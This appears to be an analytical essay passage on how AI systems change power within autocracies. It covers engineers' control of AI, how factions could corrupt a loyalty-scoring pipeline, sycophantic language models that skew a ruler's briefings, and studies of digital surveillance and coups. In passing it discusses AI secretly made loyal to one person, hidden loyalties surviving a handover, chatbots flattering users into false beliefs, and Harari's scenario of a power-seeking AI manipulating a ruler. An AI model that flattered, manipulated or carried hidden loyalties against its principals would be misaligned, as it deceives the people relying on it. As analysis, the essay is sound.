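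Stalin's Soviet Union is the closest test of this dependence in a party state. Stalin relied on aircraft designers and nuclear physicists whose work he could not judge and who were very hard to replace. His police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him to work on bombers in a prison design bureau. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the atomic bomb project from 1945, used stolen American designs to check what his physicists told him. The physicists got privileges and the imprisoned designers got reduced sentences, but neither group threatened Stalin's rule. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a weapons designer hands over a finished product, whereas the engineers who maintain an AI system can change it every week.

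Beria's method also weakens the claim that a ruler is helpless because he cannot evaluate technical work. He can have rivals evaluate it, for instance by paying one team for each fault it finds in another team's code. But rivals have a reason to invent faults, and a ruler who cannot read the code cannot easily tell whether a reported fault is real.

He can also divide the work, although simply hiring more people could backfire. Suppose each engineer has an independent 2 percent chance of being disloyal. If 3 engineers can each change the system alone, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 6 percent. A team of 20 makes it easy to replace anyone who refuses to work, but raises that chance to 33 percent. If every change needs two engineers, the team is a danger only if at least two members are disloyal. For a team of 20, the chance of that is 6 percent, and the two would also have to find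 each other. A large team is therefore safer than a small one only if no member can act alone.

The absence of engineers' coups from the historical record is less reassuring than it seems. No ruler has yet relied mainly on machines for force, so engineers have never had the access that would make such a coup possible. The record can also obscure technicians' role in past coups, because historians named those coups after the generals they helped.

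### Engineers allied with a senior official

The figures for divided teams hold only if engineers turn disloyal independently, which is unlikely if one official hired them all. Rear Admiral Yaycı personally chose the officers who ran the Turkish navy's loyalty scorecard. A minister who chose the engineers for a ruler's command system could fill the team with people who expected to lose their jobs, or worse, if the minister fell from power.

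An official and the engineers who work under him can each supply what the other lacks. The official has troops or police, knows the ruler's plans and can present himself to the party as a plausible successor. The engineers can keep the ruler's machines idle for a day. The official can meet them daily without arousing suspicion because he is their superior, and he may need to recruit only two or three. In August 1991, KGB communications staff cut off Gorbachev's telephones on their chairman's orders. They didn't lead the coup or choose its aims, but they prevented Gorbachev from calling Moscow.

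Gunitsky and Schneier's own scenario is of this kind, since their engineers strike a deal with an ambitious challenger and then deliberately work slowly. Their thesis is much more convincing as a claim that engineers will help a challenger than as a prediction that they will seize power themselves. Beria's fall supports it too, because the other Soviet leaders feared him rather than the physicists. He controlled the interior ministry and its troops as well as the bomb project. Less than four months after Stalin's death, the other leaders had army officers arrest him, and they accused him, among much else, of deciding on the first hydrogen bomb test without telling them.

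A ruler can make this alliance harder to form by placing the engineers under an office that commands no armed men, much as Putin keeps his bodyguards separate from the main security police. A general would then have to win over the head of that office as well as the engineers, which adds at least one more person who could expose the plot. If the head of the security police insists on running the software himself, the ruler has reason to be suspicious.

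### AI that maintains itself

If AI could repair and retrain itself, the ruler might need no engineers at all. The number of engineers could fall gradually, though. If five people supervised maintenance that 200 used to do, each would have fewer colleagues who might notice a suspicious change to the system.

Even after removing the last five, the ruler would have to trust someone, because somebody must still tell the AI what to build. Forethought describes how a company's chief executive, once AI has replaced the employees, could order it to build secretly loyal successors without anyone else having to know. In a party state, the person with this power might be the ruler, but it might also be the minister who instructs the AI on his behalf.

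The ruler could instruct the AI himself, but he could judge its work no better than an engineer's. A second AI could check the first if different people had built the two. His safety would then depend mostly on whether the last human engineers had left the systems in the state they claimed.

Handing the work over to AI might still be worthwhile for the ruler. If a human team has a 3 percent chance of betraying him each year, the chance that it does so within 20 years is 46 percent. A single handover is much safer over the same period if the chance that someone has tampered with the AI is 10 percent. But a secret loyalty in the AI that survives the handover could outlast every engineer who might have found it, whereas a disloyal engineer eventually retires or gets caught.

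## How a faction can distort what the ruler sees

Engineers who want to help a challenger can mislead the ruler about the people around him without switching off any of his systems. Gunitsky imagines a future ruler in Putin's position during the Wagner mutiny, who gets his warnings from software-sorted intercepts, filtered camera feeds and dashboards of regional reports. An alert that arrived a few hours late would look like an ordinary delay. People who cannot write code could also mislead the ruler, because a report on an official's loyalty goes through many people before it reaches him.

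### From a phone record to the ruler's desk

Suppose the security police use a model to score a general's loyalty every month from his calls, journeys and payments. Analysts have decided which officials in past cases count as disloyal, and engineers have trained the model to find people who resemble them. If the score triggers an alert, an aide or a language model writes a one-page summary, and a senior official takes it to the ruler.

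| Stage and who controls it | Hiding an ally | Incriminating a rival | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection: police, bank and telecoms staff | Leave his second phone off the monitoring list | Add a false call or payment | The phone company's or bank's own records differ |
| Labels: analysts and discipline officials | File his friends' old offences as corruption | File the rival's purged friends as plotters | Old case files, if anyone rereads them |
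| Model: engineers | Drop a type of evidence that points to him | Give extra weight to something common in the rival's career | Differences between saved versions of the model |
| Threshold: head of the unit | Raise it for his ministry | Lower it for the rival's ministry | Settings history and uneven alarm rates |
| Summary: an aide or a language model | Describe a secret meeting as routine | Leave out the innocent explanation | Earlier drafts, prompts and the underlying records |
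| Presentation: the security chief | Leave the page out of the folder | Bring it up when the ruler is already frightened | Almost none, if the briefing is spoken |

False labels affect the most people because the model generalizes from them. If analysts falsely mark a dozen officers as disloyal and all twelve once served under the same commander, the model will learn to suspect everyone who served under him, including people no analyst has named. Checking a suspect's file would not reveal the problem, because every entry in it would be correct. False data can also enter at the collection stage. The people who redirected Turkish phones to ByLock's servers did not need access to the government's systems.

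A faction can hide an ally more easily than it can frame a rival, because it can suppress a warning at any of the six stages between collection and the ruler. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of controlling each stage, it has a 47 percent chance of controlling at least one. A false accusation, however, has to get past every stage after the one where it is planted. If each later stage has a 30 percent chance of spotting the forgery, an accusation planted during collection reaches the ruler only 17 percent of the time. The official who presents the report can invent an accusation without this risk, because no later stage checks it.

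The traces help only if someone outside the faction holds them. A settings history is little use if the person who changed the threshold can also edit it. The ruler could order copies of all the records sent to his own office, but the head of that office would then know more about the elite than anyone else in the country.

### Why autocrats are badly informed already

Subordinates hid information from autocrats long before they had software to help. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, obtained internal communications between a Chinese agency that monitored online complaints and the officials above it. Complaints that accused city officials of embezzlement, graft or violence were less likely to reach superiors than complaints about pollution or schools, Stanford News (2018) reports. The people filtering the complaints mostly omitted information and seldom falsified it. Zhuang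 (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, found a similar pattern in local newspapers, which underreported corruption scandals involving senior officials from their own province, even though readers were more interested in those scandals. The newspapers did this more when the official was well connected.

Because these complaints and scandals were public, a suspicious leader in Beijing could have looked them up, which he could not do with a secret loyalty file.

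In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI could make this problem worse. Democratic leaders find out that a policy is failing through elections, a free press and opposition parties. Autocrats suppress most of this feedback, so they are drawn to software meant to measure public opinion without letting anyone vote or criticise. But the leader's ideology influences what the software measures, what it optimises and how officials interpret the results. The data therefore look objective but reflect his own prejudices.

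Officials can game a measure without AI. Chinese officials manipulated growth statistics because growth won them promotion, and some moved villagers into city apartments to meet poverty targets. Machine learning adds a feedback loop. A model trained on arrest records reproduces existing police suspicions and directs officers back to the same groups, where they make more arrests. In an autocracy, the people who could point out the mistake have good reason to keep quiet.

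The same loop could operate within an elite, and a faction could use it to destroy a network of officials just by creating an initial imbalance in who is investigated. Suppose two networks are equally disloyal, but investigators begin by spending 60 percent of their time on network A because the ruler dislikes its patron, and so find about 60 percent of their cases there. If they divide their time next year according to this year's cases, the 60:40 split continues indefinitely and every year's results seem to confirm it. If they favour the network with more cases more strongly, for instance by dividing their time in proportion to the square of each network's cases, A's share rises to 69 percent after one year, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three.

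*Spirals of Delusion* argues from examples and is mainly about policy and public opinion. Later work adds detail about how the inputs go wrong. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes officials who suppress alerts when the leadership wants stability and inflate them when it wants vigilance, and companies that overstate the reliability of the software they sell. Lim similarly doubts data from frightened Chinese officers.

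None of this work shows that a ruler with AI is worse informed overall than one without it. Software can also expose lies by comparing records that different people control, as Zero Trust did with satellite images of village roads. Leaders sometimes notice the distortion themselves. Farrell and colleagues report that Xi acknowledged the abuses in the poverty campaign and came to doubt uniform numerical targets. Errors introduced by a faction do more damage than ordinary ones because the faction can choose them and keep them consistent with one another.

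### The red health codes in Henan

The clearest documented case of officials misusing an automated status system occurred in Henan in June 2022. Customers of four rural banks could not withdraw their savings, and many travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Their health codes turned red, which kept some of them out of the city and restricted those already there. Local staff reportedly blamed a database error. Staff on the city's hotline told Global Times, a party-run newspaper, that the city had not issued the codes.

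The city's discipline authorities opened an investigation that Friday and reported the following Wednesday, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. They found that two officials had decided without authorization to turn the codes red and had ordered three others to do it. Sixth Tone reports that those three included the head of a party office for "stability maintenance" and an employee of the city's Big Data Bureau. Zhang, in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*, writes that more than 1,000 people were affected and that one of the five officials lost his job. The abuse may have continued after the punishments, as Feng (2022), in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, reported in July that some depositors had red codes once more.

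Five people in a city government could restrict the movements of more than 1,000 others without deceiving a model or inventing infections one at a time. The excuse of a technical fault was plausible enough to last several days.

The scheme failed because its victims could see their own codes, knew they were customers of the same banks, and complained online. A general cannot see his loyalty score, and he may never learn that the scores of everyone from his old regiment rose in the same week. But he has patrons who can demand an explanation, while the depositors had almost no influence. The Henan officials were trying to stop a protest, and there is no evidence that they used the codes to mislead Beijing. The case shows how easily insiders can alter a status system, but not whether they could use one to turn a ruler against his colleagues.

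Two other Chinese scandals did involve the elite, although they concerned spying rather than false records. Bo Xilai, a Politburo member, was party chief of Chongqing. His police chief, Wang Lijun, built a state-funded bugging system there, ostensibly to fight crime and keep order, and Bo used it against national leaders, according to the 2012 *New York Times* report reproduced in MCLC's *Bo spied on top officials*. PBS's *Ousted Leader Bo Xilai Reported to Have Wiretapped China's President* recounts that when a discipline official visiting Chongqing telephoned President Hu Jintao in August 2011, an electronic check revealed that someone was listening. The leadership could therefore detect the tap by some means outside Bo's control.

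The second scandal involved Zhou Yongkang, who had run the whole domestic security apparatus. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by China Digital Times, investigators accused him of tapping the phones of party leaders, including Xi, with help from the head of Beijing's state security bureau. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and the investigators answered to the leaders he had supposedly spied on. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether Zhou did it, much as a ruler can't easily judge a loyalty report written by the suspect's enemies.

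### Harari's argument about a single ruler

The historian Harari describes a much greater danger in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*. He sees a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one person, so whoever controls that person controls the state. He also thinks paranoid rulers are easy to manipulate. On this view, an autocrat who brings in a very capable AI gains a subordinate more powerful than any general.

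His main example in *Nexus* is the emperor Tiberius. Augustus had appointed two commanders of the Praetorian Guard so that neither would become too strong, but Tiberius let one of them, Sejanus, hold the post alone. Sejanus kept reporting plots, many of which he had invented, and used them to remove his opponents. He then persuaded Tiberius to move to the island of Capri, where Sejanus's soldiers carried most of the letters. Someone, perhaps the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia, smuggled a warning to Tiberius, who secretly won over Macro, the commander of Rome's night watch. Macro then brought Sejanus down.

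Harari describes an AI that seeks power for itself, and he accepts in *Nexus* that no system of the time could manipulate a regime on that scale. No experiment supports his remark that manipulating Putin would be trivial for an AI. But his argument also applies to an AI that doesn't seek power, if a human faction controls the software. Such a faction would need much more than the software, as the case of Sejanus shows. He controlled both the guard and the post, yet one letter and one officer outside his control were enough to defeat him.

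Unlike imperial Rome, a party with a working collective leadership has a body that meets regularly to check what the ruler believes. A faction would therefore have to mislead several people who have their own staff, friends and sources in the provinces. Suppose the faction has a 20 percent chance of controlling what any one leader hears. If seven leaders get their information independently and decide by majority, the faction has about a 3 percent chance of misleading four or more of them. If all seven rely on the same briefing, the chance is 20 percent again.

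Bo's fall fits the collective version. A Hoover Institution analysis from the time quotes a party scholar who said that Premier Wen Jiabao's public criticism of Chongqing reflected a consensus of the top leaders. Bo lost his post there the next day. To save him, his allies would have had to persuade several leaders, and Wen would clearly have been one of the hardest to persuade.

Collective leadership protects less well against a lie that its members want to believe. A false charge against a rising colleague may suit four members out of seven, and those four will not ask for the original records. The protection also depends on members being able to talk to each other without the security service deciding what each of them hears. As a ruler personalizes power, this protection weakens and Harari's picture becomes more accurate.

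### Language models that agree with their users

A language model that drafts briefings can distort them even if no one has tampered with it, because such models tend to agree with the person asking. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, found that conversations with flattering models left people more convinced that they were right, yet people trusted these models more and preferred them. According to TechFeed, the 11 leading models in the study endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did.

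That preference can shape how a model is trained. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become too flattering, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. A ruler's staff could repeat this mistake with a single user if they adjusted a briefing model according to which reports pleased him, and his advisers would be reluctant to point it out.

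A faction could also slant what the ruler sees through the wording of its questions to an AI model. TechTarget warns company executives that a prompt such as "explain why divestment is correct" already contains the answer. TechFeed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found wording could change the measured tendency to agree by 24 points. A security chief could ask why a general's trip to the border was suspicious instead of asking for every plausible reason for the trip. The resulting page might mislead the ruler even if every fact in it were true. The ruler could protect himself a little by reading the question along with the answer, or by having someone else ask the model for the case in the general's favour.

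Careful reasoning may not be enough to resist such briefings. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each round, the user expresses an opinion and the chatbot picks the piece of information that best supports that opinion. The chatbot is not set up to promote any particular belief, yet the user can still become almost certain of something false. This can happen even if the chatbot presents only true facts, because it still selects which ones the user sees, and even if the user is told that the chatbot may be flattering them.

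Real conversations can look similar. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages. They often restated and extended the user's idea, and sometimes dismissed evidence against it. But these logs came from people who had already fallen into delusional spirals, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. An intelligence staff would also check a briefing more carefully than most people check a chatbot.

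An AI system that flatters the ruler strengthens whatever he already believes, so flattery by itself favours no faction. Plotters can exploit it if they know whom he suspects or if they write his questions for him. If he thinks his defence minister is disloyal, the system could give him a longer and more persuasive case every week without any new evidence.

### How much should the ruler believe an accusation?

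Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a certain general is plotting. The ruler's AI system flags 80 percent of real plotters and 2 percent of loyal officials. If no one has tampered with the system and it flags the general, the chance that he is plotting rises to 68 percent.

Now suppose there is a chance *c* that the general's rivals control the system and would make it accuse him whether or not he is guilty. The odds of guilt after an accusation are then

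(0.05 / 0.95) × [0.8(1 − *c*) + *c*] / [0.02(1 − *c*) + *c*].

With *c* at 10 percent, the second fraction is 0.82/0.118, or about 7, compared with 40 for an untampered system. The chance of guilt falls to 27 percent. Even a small suspicion of tampering lowers that chance so much because an untampered system flags loyal generals so rarely that a false accusation is much more likely to come from the rivals than from an ordinary error.

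The ruler could then ask a second agency that collects its own evidence and that the rivals do not control. Suppose this agency is much less accurate, identifying 60 percent of plotters and wrongly accusing 10 percent of loyal officials.

| Chance that rivals control the first system | Guilt after its accusation | If the second agency agrees | If the second agency finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
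| 0% | 68% | 93% | 48% |
| 10% | 27% | 69% | 14% |
| 30% | 13% | 46% | 6% |
| 50% | 8% | 36% | 4% |

When the risk of tampering is 10 percent, an accusation that this mediocre second agency also supports is about as credible as one from a single system that the ruler knows to be honest.

The benefit disappears if both agencies use the same database. If rivals who control the first system can also make the second one agree, then at *c* = 10 percent the chance that the general is guilty after both accuse him is 22 percent, slightly lower than after the first accusation alone. An honest second agency would miss 40 percent of real plotters, whereas a controlled one always agrees, so its agreement is a mild sign of tampering. A ruler who only counts accusations would wrongly take the second one as further evidence of guilt.

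The ruler also has to estimate *c*, and the people best able to tell him are the ones he suspects. He can plant test cases, such as invented evidence against an official the security chief is known to favour, and see whether it reaches him. This works only until the staff learn to recognise a test.

### What independent channels cost

A separate channel needs its own informants, records and technicians, which is expensive and increases the number of people who could tip off a general under suspicion. Checking also takes time. A second opinion that takes three weeks can help the ruler before a purge, but it would come too late on the night of a coup.

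The ruler must also decide what to do when the channels disagree. Consider again an elite of 3,000 officials, 6 of them plotters, and assume that the two agencies make mistakes independently. If the ruler acts whenever either agency raises an alarm, he can expect to catch 92 percent of the plotters but also to accuse about 350 loyal officials. If he acts only when both do, he can expect to accuse about 6 loyal officials but catch only 48 percent of the plotters. A faction that controls only one agency can incriminate a rival under the first rule and protect an ally under the second. The ruler could require both agencies to agree before an arrest and respond to a single alarm with milder steps, such as moving a general away from the capital.

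Competing agencies have reason to expose each other's lies, but also to accuse each other's officials, withhold useful records and rush weak evidence to the ruler before their rival does. Or they may stop competing. Qing emperors let senior local officials report to them directly and in confidence. *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing* (Miao, Noe and Yan, 2024), a study of these reports, points out that an official deciding whether to expose a colleague had to weigh the risk of retaliation against what he could gain by colluding. Two security chiefs with damaging files on each other could face a similar choice and agree not to expose each other, and the ruler would see only that both agencies had stopped reporting problems.

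An agency strong enough to expose the main security service is also strong enough to replace it. Tiberius rewarded Macro with Sejanus's old command, and by some ancient accounts Macro had Tiberius killed six years later.

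## Studies of digital surveillance, coups and elite splits

Autocrats have used digital surveillance for more than twenty years, so comparing many countries might show whether it makes coups rarer. Political scientists have begun to do this, but most of their studies measure something other than coups.

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) and *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) examine how digital tools affect control of the public. *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) and *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026) deal with the ruling elite. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2018) is the only one of the five that counts coups, but it concerns published economic statistics rather than surveillance.

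| Study | Sample | What varies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantz and colleagues | Autocracies worldwide, 2001–2017 | Experts' ratings of six kinds of online repression | Protest, state violence, collapse of the regime |
| Xu | About 2,860 Chinese counties, 1994–2017 | Whether a police surveillance system is complete | Security and welfare spending, political arrests |
| Yoo and Moon | 81 autocracies, 2000–2014 | Online disinformation by the regime | Survival of the leader |
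| Martínez Pérez | 65 autocracies, 2000–2023 | Adoption of AI surveillance | Elite unity, personalization, size of the ruling coalition |
| Hollyer and colleagues | Autocracies, 1980–2010 | Economic data that the government publishes | Successful coups |

### Protest and the survival of regimes

Frantz and colleagues built their index from experts' ratings of how much each government monitored, censored and shut down social media, filtered and shut down the internet, and set up its own substitute platforms. They then compared each regime with itself over time, so permanent differences between, say, Cuba and Kuwait could not explain the result. When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 58 percent.

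Torture and political killing increased as digital repression increased, apparently because surveillance helps the police choose their targets. In Egypt, for example, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures after 2016.

The evidence that digital repression helps regimes survive is much weaker. Regimes with a digital repression score one unit higher were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of 3.7 percent, but the effect was not significant under two other standard statistical methods. When Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. Regimes that use a lot of digital repression may therefore last longer, but increasing it did not measurably reduce a regime's risk of collapse.

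Xu's work on China has a better research design but is less closely related to coups. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell which citizens are dangerous has to use welfare and public services to keep everyone content, but that arresting the dangerous ones is cheaper once surveillance identifies them. China's Golden Shield Project gave the police this ability by linking population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a petitioner on the watch list booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

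The Ministry of Public Security introduced the system in stages, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties still waiting for it. After the first phase, counties with a completed system spent 11.6 percent more on public security than the comparison counties. A more cautious method gave a difference of 3.6 percent. A later phase added street cameras, and counties that had them arrested on average about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an overall average of 0.13 per county. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with surveillance.

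Xu conjectures that surveillance also lowers the risk of a military takeover, because a ruler who stops protests early has less need of the army. This is plausible, since generals who are called on to clear the streets can ask for something in return. But the conjecture cannot be tested with Xu's county-level data, because county governments don't have coups.

Xu's argument about citizens may also apply to officials. A ruler who does not know which colleagues are disloyal has to keep all of them content with posts, budgets and tolerance of their corruption. If software could identify the disloyal ones, he could remove them and give the rest less. This would be riskier than cutting welfare for citizens, because a general who loses his privileges still commands troops.

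Other evidence suggests that surveillance has limits even against protest. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China kept rising while its digital controls expanded. They acknowledge that dissent might have risen faster without the controls, so this is consistent with the cross-country result. The rise does show that people with strong grievances about wages or land will protest under heavy surveillance.

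A fall in protest could make coups either rarer or more common. Protests in the capital give plotters a pretext and show undecided officers that the ruler is in trouble. But protests can also overthrow the whole elite, which gives its members a reason to stand by a ruler they dislike.

### Economic transparency and coups

Hollyer and colleagues built a formal model around this second effect, in which a ruler chooses how much economic information to publish. Publishing it helps citizens learn that others share their view of the government, which raises the probability *p* that a revolt brings down the regime. If the elite removes the ruler, the visible split raises that probability to *ωp*, where *ω* is greater than 1.

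The ruler takes a share *λ* of the regime's income, which is more than half, and leaves 1 − *λ* to the elite. After a coup the elite would get *λ* instead. A factor *r*, equal to at least 1, represents the extra benefit of staying united. The elite keeps the ruler as long as

(1 − *p*)(1 − *λ*)*r* ≥ (1 − *ωp*)*λ*.

If *λ* = 0.6, *r* = 1, *ω* = 3 and the chance of a revolt is 5 percent, keeping the ruler is worth 0.38 to the elite and removing him is worth 0.51, so the elite gains from a coup. Once the chance of a revolt reaches about 14 percent, the elite does better by keeping him in power. The ruler can therefore protect himself from the elite by making the whole regime, including himself, somewhat more vulnerable to the public.

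A ruler needs less of this protection if their removal would destabilize the regime more. With *ω* = 5, the chance of a revolt has to reach only about 8 percent. In the model, this is why personalist dictators, on whom the whole regime depends, publish less than other autocrats.

Hollyer and colleagues tested the argument by counting how many of 240 economic indicators each government reported to the World Bank. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a 35 to 40 percent lower risk that a coup would remove the leader. For a new leader in one type of regime, the estimated first-year risk was about 3.25 percent when the government published very little and 1.75 percent when it published a lot.

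The estimates are imprecise because they depend on only 36 or 37 successful coups. In one set of models, the data were compatible with any reduction between 3 and 58 percent. The data exclude failed attempts, so the result could mean that insiders attempt fewer coups or that more of their attempts fail. Hollyer and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and they note that competent governments may be better at both collecting statistics and controlling rivals.

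Transparency also puts the party's rule at risk. In earlier work, the same three political scientists found that an increase of one standard deviation in transparency raised the risk of democratization by 38 to 61 percent. A leader might accept that risk to protect himself from his colleagues, who would have good reason to prefer secrecy.

The model implies that if digital surveillance of the public makes revolt less likely, the elite has less to fear from removing the ruler. In the first example, cutting the chance of a revolt from 15 to 5 percent would turn a coup from a slightly bad choice into a good one. Surveillance of the public could therefore make coups more tempting, unless the ruler also watches the elite closely enough to stop them from organising. The model cannot be used to estimate how much elite monitoring would help, because it treats the elite as a single person whose attempts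 to remove the ruler always succeed. None of the five studies tests the combined effect of monitoring the public and the elite.

Openness within the elite may also protect a ruler. Hollyer and colleagues mention a model by Carles Boix and Milan Svolik in which coups are rarer when the ruler's colleagues can see whether he is gathering more power. AI monitoring instead lets the ruler see what his colleagues are doing, without showing them what he is doing.

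### Elite unity and factional conflict

Of these studies, Martínez Pérez's is the closest to the question of elite monitoring. Martínez Pérez argues that autocrats used to depend on parties for information about who was loyal, and that AI surveillance lets them get it directly. Officials who know that the ruler might label them as plotters hide their opinions and talk less to each other. This makes it harder for them to bargain as a group, so the ruler can share power with fewer people.

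The results fit this argument. After a regime adopted AI surveillance, its party elite became more cohesive, power became more personal and the ruling coalition shrank. Martínez Pérez also found that the ruling party's local branches grew stronger and that opposition parties held fewer seats. The study compares each regime with itself over time and removes changes that affected all regimes in the same year.

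The paper does not measure coups, and its findings could imply either a lower or a higher risk of them. A divided elite whose members cannot talk to each other is less able to plot. But a smaller coalition leaves more officials outside it with a grievance, and in Baturo and Olar's data, dismissals appear to make coup attempts more likely. The sample also includes many regimes that allow opposition parties, unlike single-party autocracies. Martínez Pérez expected surveillance to have a weaker effect on unity in older parties, and the ruling parties of China, Vietnam and Cuba are all old.

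Rulers can also use digital tools other than surveillance against rivals. Yoo and Moon found that leaders whose regimes used online disinformation more actively were more likely to stay in power. They argue that false stories help a leader justify purges and deter or silence his opponents within the elite. For example, a ruler who has dismissed a popular general can spread claims on social media that the general was a traitor, which makes it harder for other officers to defend him.

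However, the study does not count coup attempts, and a leader may survive for many reasons. Disinformation that keeps citizens at home would lengthen his rule even if it had no effect on his colleagues. The data also end in 2014, long before language models could write propaganda.

In a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association, Sam Handlin, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, argues that digital surveillance lowers the risk of coups but worsens conflict between factions. He reasons that it is more powerful than older methods but also gives more people access to the tools. Only a three-sentence abstract is public, and it describes no data, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

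Digital surveillance could plausibly help a faction spy on rivals within the regime. Building a network of informers takes years, and usually only the main security services have one, while any well-funded agency or provincial leader can buy spyware. Brookings' *How digital espionage tools exacerbate authoritarianism across Africa* warns that such software could help security officials monitor civilian members of their own governments. In China, Bo Xilai bugged national leaders from Chongqing.

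Suppose two Politburo members can each record the other. Neither can safely recruit officers for a coup, but each can collect evidence of the other's corruption and take it to the ruler. This needs no troops and is less risky than a coup, so the rivalry could intensify while coups became rarer, and a study that counted only coups would miss most of the conflict. The rivalry could also end in a preemptive coup if one of them learned that the other's evidence had reached the ruler.

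### Loyalty, fear and the wrong kind of surveillance

Measures of elite unity come largely from outside experts. Martínez Pérez, for example, uses V-Party, a dataset in which country experts rate political parties. These experts can see whether senior officials contradict each other in public, but not what the officials think. If surveillance makes officials hide their disagreements, experts will rate the party as more united even if nobody in it has become more loyal.

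Expert ratings of elite unity may miss a coming split. In April 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues celebrated his seventieth birthday with lavish praise and a medal, but six months later they dismissed him. An expert who rated the Soviet leadership's unity that spring might well have given it a high score.

Martínez Pérez's own explanation, that surveillance leads officials to falsify their preferences, makes this problem worse. The rise in measured unity may therefore reflect fear. Fear can still prevent coups, but it protects a ruler less in a crisis than loyalty does. Two elites could get the same unity score even if 70 percent of one and only 10 percent of the other secretly want the ruler gone. The first can desert him within hours once its members discover how many of them agree, but the second probably will not.

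Research on ordinary citizens suggests that the best-informed people may hide their views the most. In Kazakhstan, according to *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, people who follow foreign or alternative media have more reason than others to censor themselves, because they know their views differ from the official line. Senior officials know far more than most citizens about what is going wrong, so their silence may be an especially poor sign of agreement.

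The surveillance measures have a different flaw. They mostly record what governments do to the public. Only one of the six ratings that Frantz and colleagues use concerns monitoring, and it covers social media. A government can score highly by crude means such as switching off the internet. South Sudan therefore has a higher average score than China, whose surveillance is far more advanced.

Newer data have the same focus. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that the number of countries with above-average digital repression rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025, on a measure that covers surveillance, censorship, shutdowns and disinformation. The technologies in Martínez Pérez's paper, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, are also mainly tools for watching crowds and suspects. In a summary of their review of research on digital authoritarianism,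 Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025) list the general population, foreign populations, marginalized groups and opposition groups among the targets, but not the ruling elite.

A ruler could tap every general's phone without changing his country's score on any of these measures. The scores may even show more freedom when the leadership is monitoring officials more closely. Frantz and colleagues mention research showing that Chinese censors often leave up posts about local corruption, which lets the leadership monitor local officials. An index of censorship would count this as greater freedom.

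A poor measure makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose that elite monitoring reduces coups, that public surveillance has no effect on them, and that the correlation between elite monitoring and public surveillance is 0.3. A study that used public surveillance as a stand-in for elite monitoring would then find less than a third of the true effect. If public surveillance also affected coups, for example by removing the elite's fear of revolt, the study could even find an effect in the wrong direction.

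### Which regimes adopt surveillance

Some regimes buy surveillance because they are already secure and rich enough to afford it, and others because they are afraid. Either reason can make surveillance correlate with coups even if it has no effect on them.

In a hypothetical set of 100 autocracies, 50 are secure, with a 1 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and 50 are fragile, with a 5 percent chance. Surveillance has no effect on these chances. If 40 of the secure regimes and 10 of the fragile ones buy it, the average risk is 1.8 percent among the buyers and 4.2 percent among the rest, so surveillance would seem to cut coup attempts by more than half. If instead 10 of the secure regimes and 40 of the fragile ones buy it, surveillance would seem to more than double coup attempts.

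Comparing each regime with itself removes this bias only if the regime's security stays the same over time, but it often changes just when the ruler buys the technology. Turkey's government, for example, built its loyalty scorecard after the failed coup of 2016, when President Erdoğan was also removing opponents and gathering power. In a statistical model, a change that the failed coup made possible could look like an effect of the scorecard. The same problem could affect Martínez Pérez's finding on personalization, because a ruler who is already gaining power over his colleagues can more easily buy surveillance systems and use them as he likes.

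Xu's study has the best defence against this problem. The Chinese authorities spread 660 pilot counties and districts for the camera system fairly evenly across the provinces, and past political arrests did not predict which ones they chose. The pilot and comparison counties are therefore reasonably alike. No one distributes surveillance among countries in this way, so cause and effect are hardest to separate in the cross-country studies, which are the most informative about elites.

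### Too few coups to count

Even with perfect measures, researchers would have too few coups to study. Five communist parties now rule countries, including North Korea's. If each country has a 1 percent chance of an insider coup attempt each year, researchers who watched all five for ten years could expect an average of 0.5 attempts in total. The table shows what they might see if AI halved that rate, left it unchanged or doubled it.

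| Yearly chance of an attempt | Expected attempts | Chance of seeing none | Chance of seeing two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (halved) | 0.25 | 78% | 3% |
| 1% (unchanged) | 0.5 | 61% | 9% |
| 2% (doubled) | 1 | 36% | 26% |

Ten years without a coup attempt would be unsurprising in all three cases, and a decade of data would not come close to settling whether AI had halved or doubled the rate. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that AI had halved the rate at only 68 percent after a decade without an attempt, and at 26 percent after a decade with one or more.

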